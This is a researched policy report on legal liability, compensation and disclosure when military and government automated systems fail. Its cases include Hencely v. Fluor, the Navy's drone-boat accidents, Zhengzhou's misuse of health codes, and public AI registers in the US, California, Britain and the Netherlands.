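On Veterans Day in 2016, Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, confronted a man walking towards a race at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The man, Ahmad Nayeb, detonated a suicide vest. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17, and it left Hencely permanently disabled.

Nayeb worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, an American company. The Army required Fluor to hire Afghans where possible, and had cleared Nayeb despite knowing of his past with the Taliban. But the Army's investigation found Fluor primarily responsible. Fluor's staff had let Nayeb borrow tools he did not need for his job, and he used them to make the bomb. They also failed to escort him off the base after his shift, so he went unnoticed for nearly an hour.

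Lower courts dismissed Hencely's claim against Fluor, holding that nobody could bring state-law claims against a contractor over combatant activities under military command, even if the contractor had disobeyed the military. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* on 22 April 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the combatant activities exception protects the government's decisions, and that the government had "neither ordered nor authorized" what Fluor allegedly did. The ruling allows Hencely's case to continue but does not establish that Fluor is liable.

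Justice Samuel Alito's dissent, which Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh joined, argued that the Constitution leaves war entirely to the federal government. Fluor plans to blame the Army for clearing Nayeb, so a jury may have to judge a military decision, and lawyers may question commanders and demand sensitive documents. Alito also pointed out that under South Carolina law, Fluor might have to pay all of Hencely's compensatory damages even if the Army was partly at fault, because the Army is immune. Under that rule, the supplier of a targeting program could have to pay for an accident that was mostly the operator's fault.

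The dissent is right that a trial may expose military decisions, but its preferred rule would have protected a contractor that ignored the military's safety instructions. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) suggests that Congress could still change the result by passing a law protecting contractors in combat, as it already has for atomic weapons testing. Miller Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability* (2026), a law firm's alert, concludes that the ruling weakens key defences. Contractors are likely to reconsider their prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026).

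### Precise specifications for a learned model

Suppose the Army buys a model that identifies enemy vehicles in drone footage. The model labels an American truck as hostile, a crew fires, and the soldier driving it loses a leg. The *Feres* doctrine bars her from suing the Army, and her claim against the supplier depends on what the Army approved.

The contract might require the model to identify only 98% of vehicles correctly. That allows 200 mistakes in every 10,000 identifications, so a single mistake, however serious, does not show that the model failed to meet the specification. But like the air conditioner contract, this one specified a result, and the supplier chose the training data. If the supplier included too few images of trucks at night, that was not the Army's decision, and the driver should be able to sue.

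The Army might instead approve the finished model, including all its weights (learned numerical settings). This would be the most precise specification possible, and every copy would conform to it. But an official cannot tell from billions of weights that the model confuses trucks at night. Courts have refused to treat a signature alone as approval. In 1989, a federal appeals court held General Dynamics liable for the deaths of five Navy divers in a submarine's diving chamber, because the Navy had signed off on the company's drawings without substantively reviewing the design.

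The supplier's position is much better if the Army tested the model at night, found that it misidentified 6% of trucks and decided to use it anyway because waiting would lead to more deaths. In that case, an official has weighed the risk that led to the driver's injury, as someone presumably did with the hatch in Boyle.

Suppliers can argue that specifications need only be "reasonably" precise. Nobody specifies how an aircraft will behave in every gust of wind, and courts have often accepted a long exchange between military and company engineers as approval of a design. The military may also have supplied the training data or decided how many false alarms it would tolerate. If suppliers had to pay for every unforeseen error, some might refuse to sell to the military.

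Claimants can reply that the defence exists to protect government decisions, so it should not apply if no official considered the weakness that caused the injury. Skubisz-Gonzalez's *Has the law of products liability kept up* makes a related argument about IVAS, an Army mixed-reality headset. A 2022 audit found that the product description had no measure of user acceptance, although user acceptance was the Army's only test of whether the headset was acceptable. Microsoft developed the headset, and Anduril, a defence technology company, took over the contract in 2025. If Anduril's software fails on Microsoft's hardware, an injured soldier may not know which company to sue.

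*Hencely* strengthens the claimants' argument because the majority relied on the air-conditioner example. But Fluor was providing a service, and the Court left *Boyle*'s test for equipment unchanged. A supplier that can show that the government tested its equipment in detail still has a good defence.

The duty to warn could discourage AI developers from testing their models. Courts generally ask what the supplier actually knew, so a developer that tests thoroughly will have more dangers to report than one that barely tests. The military can correct this by writing testing and reporting duties into the contract. A supplier that skipped the tests would then be disobeying the military's instructions, which is what Fluor allegedly did.

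### Updates after approval

If the Army approves a model in January and the supplier retrains it in June, the model in use is no longer the one the Army approved. If the June version is better in snow but worse at night, the supplier cannot rely on the January tests to show that the Army accepted the new weakness. If the supplier installed the update without permission, its position would be close to Fluor's.

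The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for new testing after changes to a system, which gives officials a chance to approve the new version. But if updates arrive every week, approval could become a formality, which would weaken the supplier's legal defence. Suppliers therefore have a legal reason to update less often, even when an update would make the model safer. The duty to warn partly offsets this incentive, because a supplier that knows of a fault and doesn't disclose it can lose the defence.

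The injured driver would be worst off if the supplier reported the fault and offered a fix, but the Army declined the fix to avoid interrupting an operation. The Army would be immune, and the supplier could say the Army had knowingly chosen to keep the old version. If the Army had retrained the model on its own data, the supplier could also argue that the Army had caused the fault, and the driver might need classified footage to disprove this.

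### Indemnities and liability caps

The government can also indemnify defence contractors, under Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, against "unusually hazardous or nuclear risks" that their insurance does not cover. The contract has to define the risk, and a senior official has to approve the indemnity. The indemnity does not cover losses caused by wilful misconduct or bad faith by the company's senior managers. A company seeking this protection for an autonomous weapon would have to argue that the weapon's risks were unusually hazardous.

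The US government agreed to indemnify the contractor KBR for its work restoring Iraqi oil production, and initially kept the wording secret. In 2012, a jury awarded $85 million to 12 Oregon National Guard soldiers who had encountered a toxic chemical at a water plant where KBR was working. An appeals court later threw out the verdict because the Oregon court had no jurisdiction over the company. If the verdict and the indemnity had both held, taxpayers would have paid for much of the harm.

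The SAFETY Act of 2002 covers anti-terrorism technology, including products sold to private buyers such as stadiums. If the Department of Homeland Security designates a product under the Act, the seller's liability for a terrorist attack cannot exceed the insurance that the department requires it to carry, and victims cannot claim punitive damages. If the department also certifies the product, courts presume that the government contractor defence applies unless the seller misled the department through fraud or wilful misconduct. The seller of an AI weapons scanner used at a private stadium could therefore have protection that otherwise depends on selling to the government.

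These protections affect victims very differently. Suppose a faulty model causes $50 million of harm, and its supplier would be liable for all of it without the protections. The supplier has $20 million of insurance and enough money to pay the rest.

| Protection | Victims receive from the claim | Insurer pays | Supplier pays | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $20 million | $30 million | Nothing |
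| Government contractor defence | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Public Law 85-804 indemnity | $50 million | $20 million | Nothing | $30 million |
| SAFETY Act designation, after a terrorist attack | $20 million | $20 million | Nothing | Nothing |

An indemnity is the best of these protections for victims, especially if the supplier is a start-up that could not pay $30 million itself. But it also removes much of the supplier's financial incentive to be careful, so the government has to supervise the work more closely.

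### Payments to civilians abroad

Foreign civilians have fewer options against the US government, because the Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. If a US military truck with faulty driving software hits a pedestrian abroad, the family can apply for compensation under the Foreign Claims Act of 1942. Military claims officers decide whether to pay, and the family cannot appeal to a court. The act excludes harm from combat, so it would not cover a drone strike on the wrong house.

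After a strike that harms civilians, commanders may offer a condolence payment. A law passed in 2019 let the Pentagon spend up to $3 million a year on such payments worldwide. Commanders offer them to express sympathy, without admitting fault. Families have no right to a payment, and the amount does not have to match their loss.

Civilians also have to persuade the military that it harmed them. On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. No autonomous system was involved. The military first described the attack as a successful strike on a terrorist, and admitted the mistake a week after a *New York Times* investigation. It offered the relatives money but did not say how much, and it disciplined nobody. If software had identified the target, the family would have found it even harder to learn what went wrong.

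*Hencely* may make it easier for foreign civilians to sue contractors. In 2009, an appeals court dismissed claims by Iraqi detainees who said contractors had abused them at Abu Ghraib prison. The court relied on the broad reading of the combatant activities exception that the Supreme Court has now rejected. But a civilian suing over a targeting model would still have to find out which company supplied it.

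### Defect reports and secrecy

The US military has extensive systems for reporting defects. Units file deficiency reports on faulty equipment, and suppliers must report certain serious defects in common parts to a database they share with the government. The public cannot search either set of reports. When a fault looks dangerous, commanders can ground every aircraft of the same type. This works much like a recall, except that no outside regulator can order it.

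After a serious accident, the military services usually hold a safety investigation to prevent a repeat. Investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the military does not use their statements for discipline or damages claims. This encourages people to admit mistakes but keeps useful evidence from victims. In 1984, the Supreme Court ruled that the Air Force could withhold such statements from the makers of an ejection seat, whom an injured pilot was suing. The services often hold a separate investigation whose report they can publish.

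Some of the published information consists only of totals, which do not identify failures of autonomous software. For example, the US Navy had more of its most serious aviation and ship accidents in 2026 than in any of the previous ten years (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy reports highest number of Class A aviation, afloat mishaps*). The Pentagon's independent testing office reports to Congress every year on major weapons, partly in public, but in May 2025 the defence secretary ordered its staff cut by about half.

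Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) can see classified material, but the public has to wait for a censored version. *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (Ceder, 2026) describes a GAO report on the Navy's autonomous systems that was classified in 2025. GAO released a public version in June 2026.

Secrecy can also decide a lawsuit. In 1948, a B-29 bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, killing three civilian engineers, among others. Their widows sued, but the Air Force refused to show the accident report even to the judge, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1953. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained no details of the secret equipment. Armed forces have good reasons to hide a targeting model's weaknesses, which enemies could exploit. But a judge who cannot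 see the evidence cannot tell whether officials are withholding it to protect soldiers or to avoid embarrassment.

### The crash of an uncrewed fighter

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet that General Atomics is developing for the US Air Force, crashed after take-off from the company's airport in California. Nobody was hurt. The company announced the crash the same day in its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026) and paused test flights. Its *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), published on 21 May, attributed the crash to an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company had corrected the software after a joint review with the Air Force.

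Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026) attributes the crash to a fault in a newly designed autopilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) distinguishes this autopilot from the "AI pilot" software that other companies are developing to choose the jet's manoeuvres. As far as the published account shows, the crash was therefore a failure of conventional flight control.

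The six-week pause was about as long as Waymo took to fix its cars after the construction-zone incidents in the Bay Area. General Atomics was competing with Anduril for a production order, so it had a strong commercial reason to find the fault quickly. But both organisations that investigated the crash wanted the programme to succeed, and an Air Force colonel described it as "failing forward". General Atomics explained the cause of its crash in one sentence, while Waymo had to give its regulator a dated account of each incident.

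### The Navy's drone boats

The Navy told the public much less about accidents involving its autonomous boats. On 23 June 2025, a support vessel was towing one out of a Californian harbour when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated and capsized the support vessel, throwing its captain into the water. Other crews rescued him, and he declined medical attention.

DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* first reported the incident about a week later, using anonymous sources. The Navy said the unmanned vessel had received an "inadvertent command" but would not say whether a person or a malfunction had sent it. The AI Incident Database's public entry, *Incident 1561*, repeats the Navy's phrase.

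*Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), gives a fuller explanation. Someone on the dock had accidentally disabled the lock that kept the boat out of autonomous mode. In that mode, the L3Harris software had to keep the boat 80 metres from everything else, but the boat was still tied to the vessel towing it. L3Harris said the operator was not its employee. The boats later received a physical button to block accidental commands and a clearer display of their current mode.

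During a test in July 2025, a drone boat stalled, and another hit it and jumped over its deck. Reuters revealed the collision in August after obtaining videos. It also reported, citing two sources, that the Pentagon had indefinitely paused an L3Harris software contract worth nearly $20 million. The pause was a quicker penalty than most suppliers of faulty welfare software have faced, but the Pentagon did not announce it.

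The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, also reported a failure involving Anduril's software. In a May 2025 test, the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats, but boats rejected their inputs and stopped in the water, and crews spent the night towing them away. In an internal report the newspaper saw, Navy personnel said company representatives had misguided the military. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril told Reuters, which had documented other failures, that these were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests.

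If the captain in the June accident had been seriously injured, his claim against the government would have depended partly on who employed him. A sailor could not have sued the Navy, but a civilian who did not work for the government might have been able to if a Navy employee had sent the command, because maritime laws waive the government's immunity for some accidents at sea.

A claim against the suppliers would probably have been about the missing button. If the Navy had approved a design in which one message from the dock could unlock autonomous mode, *Boyle* might have protected the suppliers. If the Navy had only asked for boats that stayed 80 metres from obstacles, the missing button would have been like the air conditioner's missing safety feature. The captain would have needed the contract to find out which the Navy had done, and he might have had to sue before he could see it.

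## Public AI projects in China

Courts, auditors and newspapers sometimes expose failures that the US military would prefer to keep secret. In China, the courts, auditors and most of the press answer to the Communist Party, as do the officials who run public systems. The party can remove those officials without a lawsuit, election or public inquiry, but it also strongly influences how much anyone else learns about what they did.

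The state also pays for much of the technology. Under the Shenzhen Municipal Government's grant guide, *2025年深圳市政务人工智能开放场景应用专项资金申请指南* (2025), a firm that develops an AI product for one of the government's published needs can receive up to 5 million yuan (about $735,000) once the product is in real use. The city may judge the product partly on a report from the department that asked for it, so neither the firm nor the department has much reason to mention faults at that stage. *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age*, from the state think tank CAICT, lists more than 50 large models that companies built and provincial and local governments deployed.

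### The State Compensation Law

Under the National People's Congress' *State Compensation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2010), people and companies can claim compensation if a state body or its staff unlawfully harm them while using official powers. If the victim has died, heirs can claim. But the law covers only certain kinds of harm:

- unlawful detention and other unlawful restraints on personal freedom
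- violence, misuse of weapons, and other unlawful acts that injure or kill someone
- unlawful fines, seizures, freezing of property and cancellation of licences, and other unlawful acts that damage property

The state does not compensate people for what officials do outside their duties, for harm that victims cause themselves, or where another law exempts it from paying. The 2010 amendment added payments for mental injury with serious consequences. The 2012 amendment kept the same list of acts against the person, as HRIC's *Annex B* (2015) shows.

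A driver wrongly fined by a city's software would have a fairly simple claim for a refund. Someone whose welfare payments stopped because of a faulty model would have to argue that the decision was an unlawful act that damaged their property. Even then, the law generally covers only direct property losses, so a claimant who lost a home while waiting would probably not recover its value. The law does not list loss of privacy or discrimination among the harms it compensates.

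A Chinese agency that entrusts its powers to a company remains liable for how the company uses them, so outsourcing makes less difference than it does under the US Federal Tort Claims Act. After paying compensation, the agency is supposed to recover some or all of the money from any staff or contractors who acted intentionally or with gross negligence. American public employers nearly always cover their staff's liability, so on paper Chinese officials face more personal financial risk. A claimant who seeks only compensation must first apply to the agency that caused the harm, and can sue if it refuses, offers too little or does not pay within two months. A claimant who is also challenging the agency's decision, in court or through an official review, can ask for compensation at the same time.

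### Administrative lawsuits and party discipline

The Administrative Litigation Law lets people ask a court to cancel an agency's decision or declare it unlawful. The agency must prove the decision was lawful, which should help someone who cannot see how a program reached that decision. But courts hear challenges to particular decisions, not to a whole policy, and they do not accept lawsuits against party bodies. A claimant could therefore win while the system keeps running for everyone else, as happened for years with Robodebt.

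Du Baoliang, a vegetable seller, sued the Beijing traffic police in 2005 over fines based on camera recordings. A traffic camera had recorded him breaking the same restriction 105 times in ten months, but he learned of the violations only when he checked his record. The police fined him 10,500 yuan. He dropped the case after the police dealt with his complaint internally, so the court never ruled on it. The camera was simple automation, but the case led to a wide debate about automated fines. Since 2021, the Administrative Penalty Law has required agencies to review such recordings before using them as evidence and to notify people promptly of violations.

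The Communist Party's discipline inspection commissions can investigate party members without a victim bringing a claim. They share staff with state supervisory commissions, which also cover officials outside the party and managers of state companies. Penalties range from a warning to expulsion from the party and dismissal from public employment, and the commissions can pass suspected crimes to prosecutors. In Bovens's terms, the forum is a body inside the official's own hierarchy, and the people harmed have no formal part in judging the official's explanation.

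The Chinese Communist Party has used its power over officials after a technical failure. During the pandemic, Chinese cities ran health-code apps that showed green, yellow or red according to a person's supposed risk of spreading Covid. In January 2022, while all of Xi'an was in lockdown, the city's system crashed for the second time in about two weeks. Within two days, the city's party authorities suspended the head of its big data bureau. The suspension came much faster than any penalty over Robodebt or MiDAS, but it did not require the city to explain the fault in detail or compensate anyone.

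### Red health codes for bank depositors

Five months later, officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, used health codes to stop a protest. This was deliberate misuse rather than a technical fault, because the software worked as officials directed.

Four rural banks in Henan had blocked withdrawals since April 2022. Depositors from across China planned to gather in Zhengzhou on 13 June to demand their money. Their health codes turned red when they arrived or, in some cases, while they were still at home. A red code was for people who had Covid, might have it or had been in close contact with someone who did. It barred them from public transport and most public places and required them to quarantine. Zhang reports in *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished* that police removed protesters and sent them home.

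Caixin's *Red Flag in Henan's Bogus Red Health Codes* (2022) reports that complaints appeared on Chinese social media on 13 June. Depositors also spoke to foreign reporters, and those interviewed by Luo (2022) for *Fortune* withheld their names for fear of reprisals. The story soon made national news. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* reports that one woman's code and those of four relatives turned red on 14 June, then green again the same day after heavy press coverage.

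*Depositors seeing red in Henan as probe made into possible bank fraud* (Cao, 2022) reports that Zhengzhou's discipline and supervision authorities announced an investigation on 17 June. Five days later, the authorities announced that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, of whom 446 had travelled to Henan and 871 had scanned a Zhengzhou code from elsewhere. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* lists the people responsible and their penalties.

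| Person | Role | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Feng Xianbin | Head of social governance at the city's epidemic command centre; made the decision with Zhang | Loss of party and government posts |
| Zhang Linlin | Feng's deputy | Serious warning within the party, and demotion |
| Chen Chong | Official who helped carry out the decision | Serious demerit |
| Zhao Yong | Official who helped carry out the decision | Demerit |
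| Yang Yaohuan | Deputy manager of Zhengzhou Big Data Development; helped carry out the decision | Demerit |

A demerit blocks promotion and pay rises for a year, and a serious demerit blocks them for 18 months. The authorities called the conduct a typical abuse of power, but no prosecution of the five has become public. Chen Zhi, a Shanghai lawyer, told Sixth Tone that these were internal party punishments and that legal responsibility would depend on further investigation.

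The investigation took five days and left important questions open. The authorities did not explain how the officials had obtained the names of the banks' customers. They said the codes were set to turn red when someone scanned them in Henan, which does not explain why a depositor in Qingdao, hundreds of kilometres away, saw her home city's code turn red too. The city's own discipline authorities ran the inquiry, so they had little reason to ask whether anyone above Feng had known.

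The announcement did not offer the depositors compensation, and there is no public record that anyone received any for a red code. Depositors whom the authorities wrongly quarantined might have had a claim for unlawful restraint. In mid-2022, the state paid about 409 yuan for each day of unlawful detention, so a week would have been worth roughly 2,900 yuan, or $430. One depositor had 370,000 yuan stuck in the banks. For someone in that position, suing over the code offered little money and some risk. In July, the authorities began repaying many customers' deposits, but this only returned their own savings.

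On 8 July, depositors' codes turned red again. Zhengzhou's big data bureau blamed "technical issues" during a system upgrade and said it had fixed them by 8 a.m., according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). One depositor said about 400 of them had planned to arrive in the city that day. A faulty upgrade should also have affected people with no money in the four banks, so a list of the codes that changed could have shown whether the upgrade was the cause. The bureau is not known to have published one. If officials had again changed the codes on purpose, the June punishments had failed to deter them less than three weeks later.

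### Rules for government use of large models

The Cyberspace Administration of China and the country's planning agency issued the main national guidance on large AI models in government, the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025). It gives models a "supportive" role in work such as answering questions from the public, drafting documents and helping police handle cases. Agencies should test a model before launch, keep and audit its logs, warn users of its limits and prepare emergency plans. If a model serves the public directly, agencies must have a process for reviewing its output, which may involve staff or other models.

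If something goes wrong, agencies should "handle and report" the incident according to other regulations. The guidelines contain no rules on compensating people or reversing decisions, and they don't require agencies to tell the public.

County governments are normally supposed to use a higher-level government's models instead of building their own, and provinces are to run shared platforms. A fault in a shared model could affect every county that uses it, but it could also be easier to fix, because the province could correct or disable the model for all of them at once. That would have much the same effect as a recall, although the government that chose the model would make the decision, not an independent regulator.

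Government use of AI may already be moving beyond a supportive role. CAICT's *政务智能体发展研究报告* (2025), written with Peking University, describes government AI agents that can make decisions independently and carry out tasks, and reports that they are moving from trials to use at scale. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest from the law firm 植德律师事务所, reports that the planning agency called for faster work on a national AI law in July 2026. It also reports that the cyberspace regulator had acted against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of a campaign against misuse.

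### Who hears about an incident

New national rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to public bodies and companies, and they count harm from software defects as well as attacks as an incident, according to DLA Piper (2025). The regulator's explanation, in Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), lists different reporting deadlines for different operators.

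| Operator | First report goes to | Time limit | For major incidents, the recipient must tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | The department protecting that sector, and the police | 1 hour | The national cyberspace regulator and police ministry, within 30 minutes |
| Central party and state bodies | Their own cyberspace office | 2 hours | The national regulator, within 1 hour |
| Everyone else | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | The national regulator, within 1 hour |

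These reporting deadlines are far shorter than the 15 days that the EU AI Act usually allows suppliers. But while a company has to report to an outside authority from the start, a central ministry reports first to an internal office, and only the more serious incidents have to go on to the national regulator.

Many AI failures would not trigger the duty to report cybersecurity incidents. According to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025), the duty begins with "relatively large" incidents, such as those involving personal information on more than a million people. The misuse of 1,317 health codes would have fallen far short of that figure. A model that wrongly rejects applicants while the computers run normally might not count as a cybersecurity incident.

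The public learns only what the authorities release. The National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) requires them to publish warnings relevant to the public during an incident, but the reporting rules do not create a public register. Outsiders who publish information about vulnerabilities or attacks must follow state rules and can be fined up to 1 million yuan for breaking them.

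Penalties also depend on who runs the network. In the worst cases, a company that neglects its security duties can be fined up to 10 million yuan, and its responsible managers up to 1 million each. If a state agency does the same, a higher agency orders it to correct the problem and the responsible staff face discipline. China's personal information law has a similar exception for state bodies. In July 2022, the regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan for mishandling personal data. At that time, nobody had publicly explained how Zhengzhou's officials got the depositors' details.

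### Xiaomi's recall

Chinese regulators disclose much more about some commercial failures. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier near roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three students. Its driver-assistance system had been steering until seconds before the crash. Three days later, Xiaomi published a timeline based on the car's data.

In September, China's market regulator announced a recall of 116,887 standard Xiaomi SU7 cars built between February 2024 and August 2025. According to the notice, the highway assistance system might not recognise, warn about or handle some extreme situations well enough, and Xiaomi would correct it with a software update.

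Xiaomi's recall came almost six months after the crash, a much longer delay than Waymo's after its cars entered construction zones. But it covered every affected car, while Zhengzhou gave the people harmed by its health codes neither a technical explanation nor a remedy. As in the United States, recall law probably explains much of this difference, since no Chinese law requires a comparable public notice for faulty decision software. Part of the difference is also that Xiaomi's cars had a defect, while the health codes were deliberately abused. Xiaomi is not wholly separate from the state either, because tax breaks for electric cars helped it sell them.

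### Censorship and missing cases

Few failures of Chinese public AI have been reported, but others may have gone unreported. In the summer of 2022, a hacker offered for sale what appeared to be a Shanghai police database with records on up to a billion people. Reporters confirmed some entries by calling people named in them, but the authorities did not publicly acknowledge a leak, and censors removed discussion of it from social media. This was a security failure rather than an AI failure, but a faulty police algorithm would be easier to hide because no one would be publicizing it by trying to sell it.

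The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors often left up harsh criticism of the government but deleted posts that might lead to collective action. If that still holds, one person's complaint about a wrong decision may stay online while censors delete attempts to organise everyone with the same complaint. Victims of Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal depended on such organising to show that their cases were not isolated mistakes.

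Official records fill few of the gaps. Chinese courts have published far fewer judgments since 2021, particularly in cases against the government, so there may be lawsuits over software that outsiders cannot find. National auditors do report problems. GMT8 Press' *Audit Work Report* (2026) notes that the follow-up to one year's audit led to discipline for more than 3,690 people, but that total does not show whether any of them had run a failed AI project. The guidelines on large models warn agencies against "redundant or ineffective construction" and forced use, which suggests that the central government knows of wasteful digital projects, though the guidelines name none.

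This makes it hard to use China to test whether elections cause agencies to withdraw failed systems. In Zhengzhou, publicity led to some codes being changed back within a day and an official losing his posts within ten days, without any election. But that happened after the story had spread nationally and state media had joined in criticizing local officials. If a city quietly kept using a faulty model or dropped one, there might be no public record of the decision.

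## What public registers and cancelled systems show

Several democracies expect public bodies to publish lists of the automated systems they use. These lists let people look beyond the famous scandals, but they describe systems rather than failures. Companies rarely have to publish anything similar.

### Four registers

The US federal inventory is the largest of the four registers considered here, with more than 3,600 entries for 2025. Its current rules come from White House budget office memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The memo requires agencies to list their uses of AI at least once a year and publish a version of the list.

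Agencies must identify "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. But the memo does not count software that only follows human-written rules as AI, so a federal version of MiDAS or Robodebt would not have to appear in the inventory, even if it wrongly accused many people.

A 2023 California law requires a yearly report on high-risk automated systems. In 2025, state agencies reported that they had none. This was hard to believe because, according to LAist's *California admits using high-risk AI*, the corrections department had assessed prisoners with a tool called COMPAS for at least a decade, and the employment department's fraud software had paused benefits for 600,000 people in the last week of 2020. In June 2026, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory*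 listed six systems in use, including COMPAS and a program that looks for unemployment fraud.

The technology department said it had found more systems because it questioned agencies more thoroughly. Agencies had already used some of the systems for years, so the increase from zero to six mostly reflects better reporting. Each agency still decides whether its systems are high-risk, and six agencies reported a high-risk system and then changed their minds. The law does not cover the courts or the University of California.

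The Californian entries can be useful to the people affected. For example, prisoners with the highest score on another tool, which predicts reoffending, cannot join the state's community reentry programmes. According to the tool's entry, the corrections department cannot change an automated score, so a prisoner has to appeal to the county that reported the criminal record. But neither this entry nor the COMPAS entry, which describes six benefits, gives an error rate.

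In Britain, central government departments have had to publish records of their algorithmic tools since February 2024. The requirement covers tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly. It is government policy, not law, with exemptions for reasons such as national security. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that departments and other public bodies had published only 33 records by January 2025. The Department for Work and Pensions published the record of its Universal Credit advances model more than three years after disclosing a trial of the model in its accounts.

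*AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026) cites a count of more than 1,500 public-sector AI contracts in Britain. Many of these probably cover tools that don't need a record, so the count doesn't show how many records are missing. The paper, published by the campaign group Open Rights Group, recommends making public bodies report incidents as well.

The Dutch government opened its algorithm register in December 2022, but no general law requires public bodies to use it. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit found 433 AI systems at 70 central government organisations, and only 5% of the systems were in the register. The auditors found this gap because they could ask the organisations directly, which an ordinary citizen cannot do.

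| Register | Basis | Observed compliance | Information about failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | White House memo, backed by a statute | Several large departments had not updated their entries by the April 2026 deadline | None required; shows which uses have ended |
| California | State law | No systems reported in 2025, six in use in 2026 | None required; lists discontinued trials |
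| Britain | Government policy | 33 records by January 2025 | None required; can mark a tool as retired |
| Netherlands | Mostly voluntary | About 5% of central government AI systems in 2024 | None required; can mark an algorithm as out of use |

None of the four registers requires a public body to report that a system has failed. All of them can show that a system is no longer in use, which is weak evidence that it failed. Most of the manufacturers in the US recall register for cars are private, yet that register is more informative than any of the four. It describes the fault and gives the number of vehicles affected.

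### The April 2026 deadline

M-25-21 also contains a rule on withdrawal. By 3 April 2026, agencies had to document certain safeguards for each high-impact use or stop using the AI. The safeguards include:

- testing before deployment
- an impact assessment, reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system
- continued monitoring for harm
- training and human oversight
- a chance for people to get a human review and appeal, where appropriate

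An agency that has not taken these precautions must stop using the system, even if it has harmed nobody. The rule could therefore prevent some failures, but it does not require agencies to compensate anyone. According to Vought, the memo creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a system without safeguards probably could not sue to enforce the memo.

The memo gives agencies several ways to keep a system running. Small, short pilots are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days and publish a summary. An agency can also decide that a use is not high-impact after all. The AI officer oversees these decisions but is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency, and so has a reason to let systems continue.

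FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, an article on what happened when the deadline passed. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required information for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors interpret colonoscopies and breast exams, and had retired four others or moved them back to development. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that did not meet the requirements.

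Other agencies avoided the requirements by reclassifying their systems. The Energy Department decided that two versions of Microsoft's Copilot at one of its laboratories were not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided the same about a records system. These decisions may well be correct, since office software rarely determines anyone's rights, but outsiders have little evidence to check them against.

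NASA said its only high-impact AI use had the proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed the independent review was unfinished. The EPA's only deployed high-impact use had not met all the requirements either. The memo required both agencies to stop these uses unless a waiver or exemption applied.

Waivers were rare. FedScoop describes one, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The tool did not need a waiver because the Energy Department did not classify it as high-impact.

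The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had neither published updated inventories nor replied to FedScoop. They may have met the requirements without publishing the evidence, and Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. But Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs, so the public lacked updated information about some of the uses that could do the most harm. The memo sets no fine for missing the deadline.

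### Why agencies cancelled 61 systems

Registers rarely explain why a system ended. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) investigates why public bodies paused or cancelled 61 systems in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. The researchers, from Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab, found the cases in 2020 by asking experts for examples and searching news reports, government documents and websites. The study therefore covers an earlier generation of technology.

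More than half of the systems, 32, were for policing and law, and 12 were for welfare and benefits. Of the 61, 31 were already in use when they were cancelled, nine were cancelled after a pilot, and three during development. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums that the researchers classified as pre-emptive, mostly on facial recognition. Some of the police forces involved may have tried the technology, but these cases are not clear examples of a system failing.

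| Factor in the decision | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| The agency's or politicians' doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concerns about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 |
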